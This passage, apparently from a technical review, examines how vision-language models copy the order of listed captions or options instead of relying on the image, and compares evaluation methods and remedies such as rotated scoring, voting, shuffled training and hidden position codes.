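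The probe recovered little information about the direction of camera movement. It picked the correct answer out of four 39.3 percent of the time at the vision encoder and 32 to 37 percent at later stages, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Changing the language model could not restore information that the encoder had not supplied.

The pattern was the opposite when the probe had to detect whether a video ran forwards or backwards. It scored 73.1 percent at the vision encoder, against a chance level of 50 percent. Within the language model, it scored 67.9 percent at layer 9, but only 51.4 percent at layer 18 and 53.0 percent at layer 26. Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that expectations about how events normally go had overridden the visual evidence.

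That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the measurement. Inside the language model, the probe examined only the last visual token. Information that disappears from there may have moved to the text tokens, where the model forms its answer, or changed into a form that a linear classifier can't detect. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* describes heads that retrieve visual content directly from the image tokens as late as layer 34, so probing one token could miss visual information that the model still uses.

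A third measurement is about the cooking questions in which the text already implies an answer. Sethuraman and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a real video, a blank one or random noise, each with a neutral and a biased prompt, and compared the probabilities for the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero if the distributions *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they diverge. The results were:

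| Comparison | Neutral prompt | Biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real video and blank video | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Real video and random noise | 1.98 | 0.10 |

With the biased prompt, replacing the video with static made almost no difference. The peak share of attention to the video also fell by half, from 70.6 to 35.2 percent. Each time the researchers made the prompt more assertive, attention to the video at the first token of the answer fell, dropping from 24.6 to 11.8 percent overall.

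A low divergence could mean that the model ignored the video, though it could also mean that the video and the text led to the same answer. A model that watches an ordinary omelette video will say "serve" is the last step, and it may say the same for a blank video because it has only the text to go on. The two distributions would then be nearly identical even if the model had used the real video. A rearranged video would avoid this problem.

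Order-related failures look more like the second kind, in which the model has the visual information but follows the text. Models that copy a displayed order often recognise the individual pictures well, and the temporal probe shows a signal that starts out strong. But encoding also seems to weaken the information about how frames relate to each other. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder, tokens from different groups of frames can't attend to each other. When Sethuraman and colleagues cut a picture into four parts and showed them as successive frames, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 76 percent when the same parts formed one grid. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the scores were 6 and 54 percent. A model might therefore recognise every step of a recipe but have only a weak record of their order.

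The evidence for order leakage itself is even weaker. It comes from one model family, and the divergence figures come from a single model. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that attention shares and output shifts are correlational evidence, and that only an intervention, such as patching, could establish a cause. Their prompts also don't separate the effect of the text prior from that of list order.

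### Text that comes before the image

Because a token can usually draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a rule known as causal attention, the layout of the prompt limits what the model can do with each part of it. If token *i* carries the query *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, token *j* the key *k*<sub>*j*</sub>, and both have *d* numbers, the weight that *i* gives to *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

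If the captions precede the photographs, every attention weight *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> from a caption token to an image token is zero. The model processes "a sleeping dog" through all its layers without access to the photograph, and can compare the two only at later tokens. By then, the captions' internal representations already include their order. If the photographs come first, each caption token can attend to them as the model processes it.

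Models use that opportunity. In the panel experiments, the image preceded the question, and 16 heads at the word "star" located the panel with the star before the model answered. When the researchers blocked those heads from the image, the model still gave the right letter in 84.9 percent of cases, so it has other ways of connecting text with image. Putting the image last removes this one, and the model has to rely on the others.

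Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, measured the loss in performance by changing only where the images appeared in the prompt. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four of their eight benchmarks. The last column shows results with their remedy, described below.

| Benchmark | Images first | Images last | Images last, with remedy |
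|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, visual reasoning | 62.4% | 45.8% | 62.6% |
| AI2D, diagrams | 82.8% | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| MMMU-Pro, expert questions | 35.8% | 31.8% | 37.8% |
| MuirBench, several images | 45.4% | 45.2% | 47.3% |

MuirBench is an exception. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model even scored higher there with the images last (40.4 percent) than with the images first (36.9 percent). Like MuirBench, the matching task has several images, so the losses on single-image benchmarks may not carry over to it.

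Gan and colleagues also placed the images at nine points between the start and the end, and describe the result as a U-shaped curve, with the middle worse than either end. They attribute this to a trade-off in which images at the start combine best with the text and images at the end benefit from being closest to the answer. Their plotted curves support the U shape, but their table of scores has identical figures for images in the middle and at the end on all seven benchmarks and for both model sizes, which is probably an error.

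Zhang found no U shape in his seven models. The averages over six datasets were:

| Place of the image | Accuracy | Answers that differ from image first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 70.8% | – |
| Between the instruction and the question | 70.9% | 4.2% |
| Between the question and the options | 67.4% | 18.5% |
| After the options | 52.2% | 41.0% |

Most of the loss, 15.2 of 18.6 points, occurs in the last step, when the image goes from before the options to after them. Causal attention should cause a loss there, because this is the only arrangement in which the model reads the options before the image. Placing the image closer to the answer doesn't seem to help, since it was only four to six tokens from the answer when it came after the options and 45 to 51 tokens away when it came at the start.

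The two studies' results may differ because their methods did. Zhang's models chose a letter in one step, and in his main test the image always stood between complete parts of the prompt. Gan and colleagues had their models generate text and inserted the image after a fixed fraction of the tokens, which can split a sentence in two. Splitting a sentence could lower the scores for images in the middle even if attention played no part. The effect of image position also depends on the model. In Zhang's study, moving the image from first to last lowered scores by an average of 9.7 points for the four Qwen models and 30.5 points for the three others.

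As with the order of answer options, accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. On the full set of 2,700 satellite images in EuroSAT, Qwen3-VL-8B was 55.2 percent accurate with the image first and 55.1 percent accurate with the image last, but 30.9 percent of its answers differed between the two orders.

### Does the place of the image change reliance on the list?

Neither study answers this question, because Gan and colleagues report overall accuracy and Zhang kept the options in a fixed order. A model that stops using the image could copy the list, but it could also guess, favour a letter or rely on a text prior.

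On two of the datasets, Zhang also showed the options one at a time, which left no list to copy. Moving the image to the end still lowered accuracy from 66.2 to 52.4 percent, a loss of 13.8 points. With the options in a list, average accuracy on the same two datasets fell from 66.5 to 49.8 percent, a loss of 16.7 points. This suggests that most of the loss doesn't depend on having a list.

The second comes from the greater effect of new letters when the image is last. In Idefics3-8B, the share of answers that changed with the letters rose from 24.4 percent with the image first to 82.4 percent with the image last. Something in the text clearly had more influence, but it can't have been the position of an option. The options didn't move, so a model that always picked the third option would have kept picking the same one. The result suggests a preference for certain letters or unstable guessing.

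A direct test would cross the place of the image with the order of the captions. The arithmetic for scrambled lists then gives the copied share separately for each placement. Suppose that a model with the photographs first recognises 70 percent of them, copies the list for 10 percent and guesses the other 20 percent. If it recognises only 40 percent when the photographs come last, it could make up the difference by copying or by guessing:

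| | Captions in matching order | Captions deranged | Copied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs first | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Photographs last, more copying | 85% | 45% | 40% |
| Photographs last, more guessing | 62.5% | 52.5% | 10% |

If the captions are in matching order, a shift to copying that order leaves the score at 85 percent, so the tester sees no effect of placement. More guessing would lower the score by 22.5 points. A benchmark with an informative order could therefore make image placement look harmless in the models where it causes the most order leakage.

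### Remedies for a late image

The simplest remedy is to put the image first, which both studies support as a default. But users often type a question before they attach a picture, and in a long conversation every new image comes after earlier text.

For those cases, Gan and colleagues propose dual-order contrastive decoding. The software runs the model on both arrangements at once. At each step it takes the 16 most probable next tokens with the image last and picks the token *t* with the highest score

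$$\text{score}(t) = (1-\beta)\,\log P_{\text{last}}(t) + \beta\,\log P_{\text{first}}(t)$$

with *β* normally set to 0.5. On Qwen2.5-VL, this brought the scores for late images up to about the level of early ones or slightly above, as the earlier table shows. It also helped Idefics2, which had collapsed from 75.1 to 29.5 percent on the benchmark MMBench and recovered to 72.6 percent. The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computation for each answer.

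The results for images in the middle are less informative than they seem, because Gan and colleagues raised *β* for them, giving 1 as an example value. At that value the first term disappears, and the software uses only the image-first run to choose among the other run's 32 most probable tokens, so it is unsurprising that the scores match those for images at the start.

Zhang tested a one-step version of the same formula and got a more mixed result. With *β* at 0.5, the Qwen models reached 74.3 percent, nearly the same as their image-first score of 74.5 percent. The other three models reached 59.7 percent, well below their image-first score of 65.8 percent. Equal weights are a poor choice for a model that does very poorly when the image comes last. Giving the image-last order less weight, by raising *β* to 0.75, improved these three models' score to 64.6 percent.

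Zhang proposes averaging the probabilities from two early image placements, before the instruction and before the question. The average had an accuracy of 71.1 percent, against 70.8 percent with the image at the start, and only 2.3 percent of its answers differed from the image-first answers. A difference that small is almost guaranteed, because the image-first result makes up half of the average and the other placement usually gives the same answer. Zhang notes that the method doesn't help if the image has to stay at the end.

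Because attention is causal, another option is to repeat the text after the image, so that the second copy of each caption could draw on the photographs. But this would also repeat the order of the captions, and the benefit for recognition might not outweigh the stronger cue to copy that order. If the second copy listed the captions in a different order, the two lists would at least not reinforce each other.

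All these remedies aim to give the image more influence, so they would reduce order leakage only where it results from weak visual evidence. Combining two arrangements of the prompt does not average out the effect of caption order if both list the captions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

### Habits from training

Architecture can explain why a late image is at a disadvantage, but not why a model would tend to follow the order of a list. That tendency probably comes from training on ordinary text, where continuing in the established order is usually correct. Narratives mostly describe events in the order they happened, instructions list steps in the order to carry them out, and answers to numbered questions follow the order of the questions.

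The order of a prompt can also affect image generators. Researchers reported in 2026 that these systems tend to put the first thing mentioned on the left of the picture, which is known as order-to-space bias. The prompt "a dog and a cat" does not specify which animal is on the left, but the generator still tends to base their positions on the word order. The bias may come from captions in the training data, if people tend to describe pictures starting from the left. This is not evidence about VLMs, which produce text from images, and they may not have the reverse bias. In the photographs in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, size predicted the order of mention far better than left-right position did.

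Gan and colleagues attribute the effect of image placement to training data that mostly put images before text. They tried to correct it by training the Qwen2.5-VL models on additional examples that mix images and text, but had little success. With the image last, scores on the eight benchmarks changed by between −5.7 and +5.9 points, and the average change was slightly negative for both model sizes. Either the effect is hard to undo or the additional examples were too few or of the wrong kind, and the experiment doesn't show which.

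Training a model to follow instructions may add to the problem. Sethuraman and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B before and after this training. When the prompt contained a false claim about the video, the share of attention that went to the video fell by an average of about 2 percentage points in the original model and about 5 in the instruction-trained models, with most of the larger drop in the late layers. Even with a neutral prompt, the ratio of attention on the video to attention on the text was 5.6 after the training, down from 17.7. Learning to follow the user's words may also teach a model to treat them as evidence. However, the experiment didn't include lists, and a false claim is a much stronger cue than the order of a list.

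Copying would be less of a risk if the model reliably tracked which input each piece of information came from. The word "bicycle" in its answer could come from the second photograph or its caption, but only the photograph is evidence of what the photograph shows. Some failures look like the model confused the two, as when Llama 3.2 11B Vision described basketball jerseys in a black rectangle because the accompanying sentence mentioned players.

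An experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* suggests that the last stage of answering doesn't check whether a concept came from the image. The researchers added the internal representation of an unrelated English noun at layer 26 while Qwen3-VL-8B was answering a question in German, French or Chinese about coloured shapes. In 74.6 percent of cases, the model wrote that noun in the language of the question, so the late layers had translated a concept that didn't come from the image. If the model uses any record of a concept's source, it would have to do so earlier, when it selects what to pass on. The experiment can't rule out safeguards at that earlier stage, because the insertion bypasses them.

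## How can order leakage be prevented or corrected?

Remedies for order leakage can have three aims. An evaluator needs a test that a model can't pass by copying the list. A user with one photograph and one list of labels needs a correct answer from the existing model. A developer wants a model that no longer copies. A better test doesn't correct the user's answer, and correcting that answer doesn't change the model.

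### Tests that copying cannot pass

The simplest protection is to draw a new random order for every item, as in the shuffled matching task. Any sample answer in the prompt also needs a new random order. Shuffling the frames provides the same protection for video, but it removes their original sequence.

In *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025), fine-tuning appeared to raise the accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision on SpuriVerse, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 39.6 to 50.2 percent. With the options shuffled, accuracy rose only from 39.8 to 40.2 percent, so almost all of the apparent gain depended on the original order. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), by contrast, shuffling the options for Qwen3.5-9B, or shuffling them differently, made only minor differences to the average biases that the study measured.

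Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, introduced a stricter method called CircularEval for their set of 3,217 questions about images. A question with *n* options goes to the model up to *n* times. Each time, the options move one place round the list, and the question counts as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. With four options, different ways of answering produce these scores:

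| How the model answers | One order, right option always first | One order, right option equally often in each place | All four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses once and keeps to that content | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Recognises the right option | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guesser has to be right four times in a row, which happens with probability (1/4)<sup>4</sup>. As the third row shows, the method can't catch a model that chooses by content without looking at the image, for example from a text prior. Liu, Duan and colleagues dealt with this separately. They checked the questions that most of a group of language models answered correctly without the image, and removed them where necessary. GPT-4 then scored 2.9 percent from the text alone.

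Among VLMs from 2023 and 2024, OpenFlamingo v2's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent in a single order to 2.6 percent under CircularEval's rotated orders, and GPT-4V's fell from 85.1 to 74.3 percent. CircularEval also separated models more clearly. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model led the smaller by 2.1 points in a single order and by 4.7 points under rotation.

The evaluator can reduce the number of runs by stopping at the first wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others, a question with four options then needs 1 + *p* + *p*<sup>2</sup> + *p*<sup>3</sup> runs on average. That is 1.3 runs for a model that guesses at random and 3.4 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. But stopping early leaves out later answers, which the evaluator needs to count how often the model followed the order of the list.

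Strict scoring also penalises random errors. A model that has no order preference but slips at random in 5 percent of its runs passes all four rotations only 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 81 percent of the time. With seven options, it passes 70 percent of the time. A control that runs the same order four times measures how much of the loss is unrelated to order.

A less strict rule can also help. The documentation of OpenCompass, a software package for evaluating models, describes a score that counts a question as correct if the model answers at least a chosen number of its reordered versions correctly. With a threshold of three out of four, the model with random slips would pass 98.6 percent of the time and the guesser 5.1 percent, while the model that always picks the first option would still score zero. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark about Japanese comics, adds a majority score for questions with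 five to seven options. The most common answer across the rotations must be correct and not tied with another.

### Combining answers from several orders

A user who needs one answer can ask the same question with the captions in several orders and take the most common answer. Suppose the four captions rotate through the four places, and the model recognises the lighthouse in two runs but picks the first caption listed in the other two. Those two picks differ, because a different caption comes first in each run. The lighthouse caption therefore gets at least two votes, and no other caption gets more than one. If the model picks the first caption in all four runs, every caption gets one vote, and the user can see from the tie that the answers followed the order and not the image.

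Averaging cancels a preference for a place only if every item occupies every place equally often. Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse gives the label "lighthouse" 3 points, "tower" 2 and "chimney" 1, and the model adds 1.8 points to whichever label comes first. The table compares three rotations with three orders that happen to put "tower" first twice and "chimney" first once:

| Label | Points from the image | Average total, three rotations | Average total, unbalanced orders |
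|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| tower | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| chimney | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The rotations give every label the same average bonus of 0.6 points, so "lighthouse" keeps its lead. In the unbalanced orders, "tower" gets most of the bonus and wins. If the image gave all three labels the same number of points, the rotations would end in a three-way tie, because averaging removes the order preference but doesn't improve the model's ability to recognize what is in the image.

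Averaging the scores or probabilities also preserves information that a vote discards. With a bonus of 2.5 points, each label would win the rotation in which it came first, and the vote would be tied. The average would still put the lighthouse one point ahead. When Zhu and colleagues combined answers from three sets of frames of the same video, averaging the option probabilities gave 59.3 percent accuracy, compared with 57.8 percent for a vote. Combining the runs did not make the answers less sensitive to option order, because all three runs listed the options in the same order. Reordering the options changed 53.4 percent of the combined answers, compared with 53.1 percent for a single set of frames.

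In VLMs, voting appears to make answers more stable without making them much more accurate. Cheng and colleagues took a vote over every possible order in eight tests, with between 2 and 24 orders per question. With voting, three small models had accuracies of 56.9, 67.2 and 65.8 percent, each within a point of that model's average accuracy with one order. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found that voting did help models that answer questions about sound. A vote over rotations did better than the original order, and a vote over all orders did better still.

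Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how averaging over more orders improves the stability of decision models, which are text models that read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option in one step. They calculated the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every tested order. Over seven datasets, the gap was 10.4 points with a single order, and averaging over 2, 4 and 8 random orders reduced it to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points.

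Rotation leaves some effects of order in place, as it did with Llama 2. On a set of questions with up to ten options, averaging over all rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, while averaging over eight random orders left a gap of 7.8. Averaging over every possible order would remove the remaining effects, but a question with just five options would need 120 runs.

A fixed correction takes less compute. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) introduced one, PriDe, for text models. In the comparison by Liu, Go and colleagues, however, a version of PriDe for list positions widened the gap from 10.4 to 12.5 points. As in the earlier test of PriDe, a fixed preference evidently explained little of the order sensitivity. Atabuzzaman and colleagues developed a correction for VLMs that varies with the model's confidence, and they report more consistent answers under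 reordering.

If repeating every question takes too much compute, the user can repeat only the doubtful ones. Zhu and colleagues measured the gap in probability between the top two options in a single run. Among the fifth of questions with the smallest gaps, 89.6 percent of the answers changed when the options were reordered, compared with 48.5 percent of the rest. A small gap is a useful warning, but repeating only that fifth would miss most of the answers that changed, since it contained just 31.6 percent of them.

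### Swapping two descriptions

With only two items, a single extra run covers every order. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EmoPrefer*, asked models which of two descriptions better fits the emotions of a person in a video, then swapped the descriptions and asked again. If *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is the description that the model prefers for video *i* in the first order and *o*′<sub>*i*</sub> the one it prefers after the swap, the swap consistency over *N* videos is

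$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,o_i = o'_i\,\big]$$

A judge that always picks the first description scores 0 percent, and one that picks at random scores 50 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the stronger models in the study, scored 79.1 percent.

The remaining 20.9 percent could come from a preference for one position or from random guessing. If the model preferred one position, this affected about a fifth of the comparisons. If it guessed at random, it must have done so in about 42 percent of the comparisons, because half of all guesses agree by chance. Counting how often the model picked each position in the 20.9 percent would help distinguish the two explanations. For a single decision, the user can accept the preferred description if both runs agree and otherwise treat the comparison as undecided.

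### Asking about one label at a time

The separate yes-or-no questions used as a control can also be a remedy. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, measured their benefits and drawbacks with Qwen3-VL. The model had to name every object in a photograph that belongs to a fixed set of categories, such as the 80 in the COCO collection. It either received the whole list of categories or answered a separate question about each one.

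Xie and colleagues found that when the model worked through a list and an object was small or partly hidden, it tended to add labels that often occur with those it had already written. In a street scene with cars and a truck, it also named a bus that wasn't there. When asked separate questions, it answered "yes" only when the visual evidence was strong enough, and it missed the truck.

The table gives the results for the version with 8 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true labels that the model finds. Both are averaged over categories.

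| Method | Precision | Recall | Computing time, relative to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 67.6% | 93.8% | 1 |
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 77.1% | 90.3% | 14 |
| Lists first, then questions about the labels found | 85.3% | 87.3% | 1.3 |

The third method, TagLLM, uses lists to find candidate labels and then asks a separate question about each. It has by far the best precision for the computation it uses, though part of the gain comes from using another model to reword ambiguous category names. The second stage can't recover a correct label that the lists miss, so an order effect in the first stage could still keep that label out of the final answer.

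Xie and colleagues didn't reorder their lists, so their study shows the drawbacks of removing a list but not how much order leakage this prevents. For the four photographs and four captions, the method takes 16 questions, one for each possible pair. The method doesn't work for the order of events, because a single event has no order. The nearest equivalent is to ask about two events at a time, then ask again with the events swapped.

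### Changing the prompt

Adding an instruction costs almost nothing, so prompt changes would be the most convenient remedy. Paruchuri and colleagues tested several on Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3, mostly with poor results. In the most promising one, the model first rewrites the evidence in a standard form and then answers. The table shows the flip rates across six orders:

| Material | Model | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
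|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, text passages reordered | Pro | 30% | 18% |
| Medical questions, text passages reordered | Flash | 26% | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro, text only, options reordered | Pro | 10% | 9% |
| CommonsenseQA, text only, options reordered | Pro | 6% | 7% |
| MathVision, puzzles with images, options reordered | Pro | 29% | 29% |
| MathVision, puzzles with images, options reordered | Flash | 35% | 35% |

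Rewriting helped Gemini-Pro with the medical texts but had no effect on the puzzles with images, where the initial flip rate was about as high. Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that the remedy doesn't transfer from text to visual reasoning. The difference could also come from what was reordered. Rewriting helped only when passages were reordered, and it made at most one point of difference in all the tests with reordered options, with or without images. However, the text-only option tests had little room for improvement, so they can't show which explanation is right. Each result also rests on only 50 or 100 questions.

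The other prompt-level remedies did no better:

- Combining the rewriting with a step that reconciles several passes undid the gain. On the medical questions, the flip rate rose from 18 to 29 percent for Pro and from 30 to 40 percent for Flash.
- More room for reasoning helped Pro on the medical questions, where raising the limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens cut the flip rate from 41 to 28 percent. On MMLU-Pro, it stayed at 11 percent.
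- A short note in the prompt about the order of the items raised the flip rate by 2.0 points on average across five models, including three openly available ones.
- Asking the model to put the material into a standard order as part of its reasoning raised the flip rate by 2.7 points for Pro and 1.3 for Flash, and lowered accuracy by almost 2 points.

A differently worded warning about order might work even though the short note failed, but a warning is not a substitute for shuffling.

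Paruchuri and colleagues also compared ways of combining runs, averaging the results over 26 combinations of model, dataset and reordered material. One order gave 62.9 percent accuracy, a vote over three orders 64.8 percent and a vote over six 64.0 percent. Answering only when two orders agreed also gave 64.8 percent, but left about a fifth of the questions unanswered. This policy flags questions that need a second look but doesn't correct any answers, because when two runs agree, the answer is the one the first run gave. On the text material, it flagged between 47 and 80 percent of the questions whose answers changed across six orders.

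### Training on shuffled lists

If a model copies because its training data rewarded copying, training on shuffled lists should weaken the habit. Liu, Go and colleagues tested this with a text model of 1.7 billion parameters and 891,107 training examples. They went through the data two or four times, with a new random order for every question each time, and compared the results with a model that saw the same orders four times:

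| Training | Average accuracy | Gap between average accuracy and accuracy in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Two rounds, new orders each time | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Four rounds, new orders each time | 67.7% | 9.5 points |
| Four rounds, same orders | 67.1% | 14.2 points |

Shuffling achieved very little compared with the baseline, but it reduced the gap by 4.7 points compared with the same amount of training without shuffling. Repeating the data apparently made the model more sensitive to order, and shuffling did little more than offset that. After four rounds, average accuracy on question types that weren't in the training data fell from 59.5 to 57.1 percent. The baseline's training data already had the correct options spread evenly across all positions, so shuffling might achieve more for a model trained on skewed data.

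Training can also reward consistency directly. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gave text models a higher reward when they made the same choice across different orders, and reported less bias on seven benchmarks. *PeRL* (2025) trained a VLM on questions whose images appeared in varying orders, and found signs that this improves spatial understanding but can impair reasoning.

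### Hiding the order from the model

The largest effects come from limiting the order information available to the model. Cheng and colleagues gave all the options in a list the same starting position code and prevented them from attending to one another. Later tokens could still attend to every option, but neither the position codes nor the attention pattern indicated which option came first. They used the same method for reordered images and solved examples. For swaps of the image and the question, they let the two attend to each other, because blocking that attention had greatly reduced accuracy.

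Over eight tests and three small VLMs, the share of questions whose answer never changed rose from 73.2 to 97.4 percent without any training. The remaining changes come at least partly from rounding, since on a small test set for LLaVA they disappeared with more precise arithmetic. Some models became less accurate in the unfamiliar arrangement, so Cheng and colleagues trained each to reproduce the original model's probabilities. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on randomly ordered lists, using the same change to the positions and attention. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly in every order:

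| Model | Original | Vote over all orders | Hidden order, fine-tuned on random orders | Hidden order, trained to match the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.3% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.6% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 71.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 58.9% | 65.8% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

The last method did better than the vote for two of the three models and needs only one run per question. Training kept every question in its original order, so randomising lists wasn't necessary once the model couldn't tell their order. A similar method called tree attention eliminated the gap between average and every-order accuracy in the text-only comparison by Liu, Go and colleagues. Average accuracy stayed at 67.9 percent when they trained the model with tree attention, and fell to 66.8 percent when they applied it to a model that was already trained.

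Making answers more stable sometimes made them less accurate. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA on a task about describing faces, changing the order of the solved examples. The model originally gave the same answer in every order for 20.8 percent of the photographs. The full method raised this to 99.0 percent, but average accuracy fell from 25.9 to 17.7 percent.

Hiding positions still leaves one way for order leakage to occur. If the captions are labeled 1 to 4, a model can write 1, 2, 3, 4 by counting, so the labels shouldn't form a sequence. The method is also unsuitable when the order carries meaning, as it does for video frames.

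### What an evaluation report should state

None of the model descriptions that Paruchuri and colleagues examined gave a flip rate, and they propose that developers publish one alongside accuracy. A flip rate alone doesn't show whether answers followed the list, however. For the matching task, a report with the following five entries would let a reader judge that. The numbers are invented:

| Entry | Example | What a reader can work out from it |
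|---|---|---|
| Order used | New random derangement for each set of captions; all orders published | Whether copying could have earned points |
| Number of reorderings | Six per set, the same for every model | Which other flip rates are comparable |
| Agreement with listed position | 35%, with 55% of photographs matched correctly | How many wrong answers followed the list |
| Re-run floor | 3% of answers change over six runs of an identical prompt | How much of the flip rate is noise |
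| Blank-image score | 90% agreement with listed position | Whether the text alone produces the copied order |

In this example, errors matched the listed position in 35 percent of all answers. Random errors would have done so in 15 percent, a third of the 45 percent that were wrong. The re-run floor is far too small to explain the difference, and the blank-image score shows that the model writes the captions in their listed order even without visual information.
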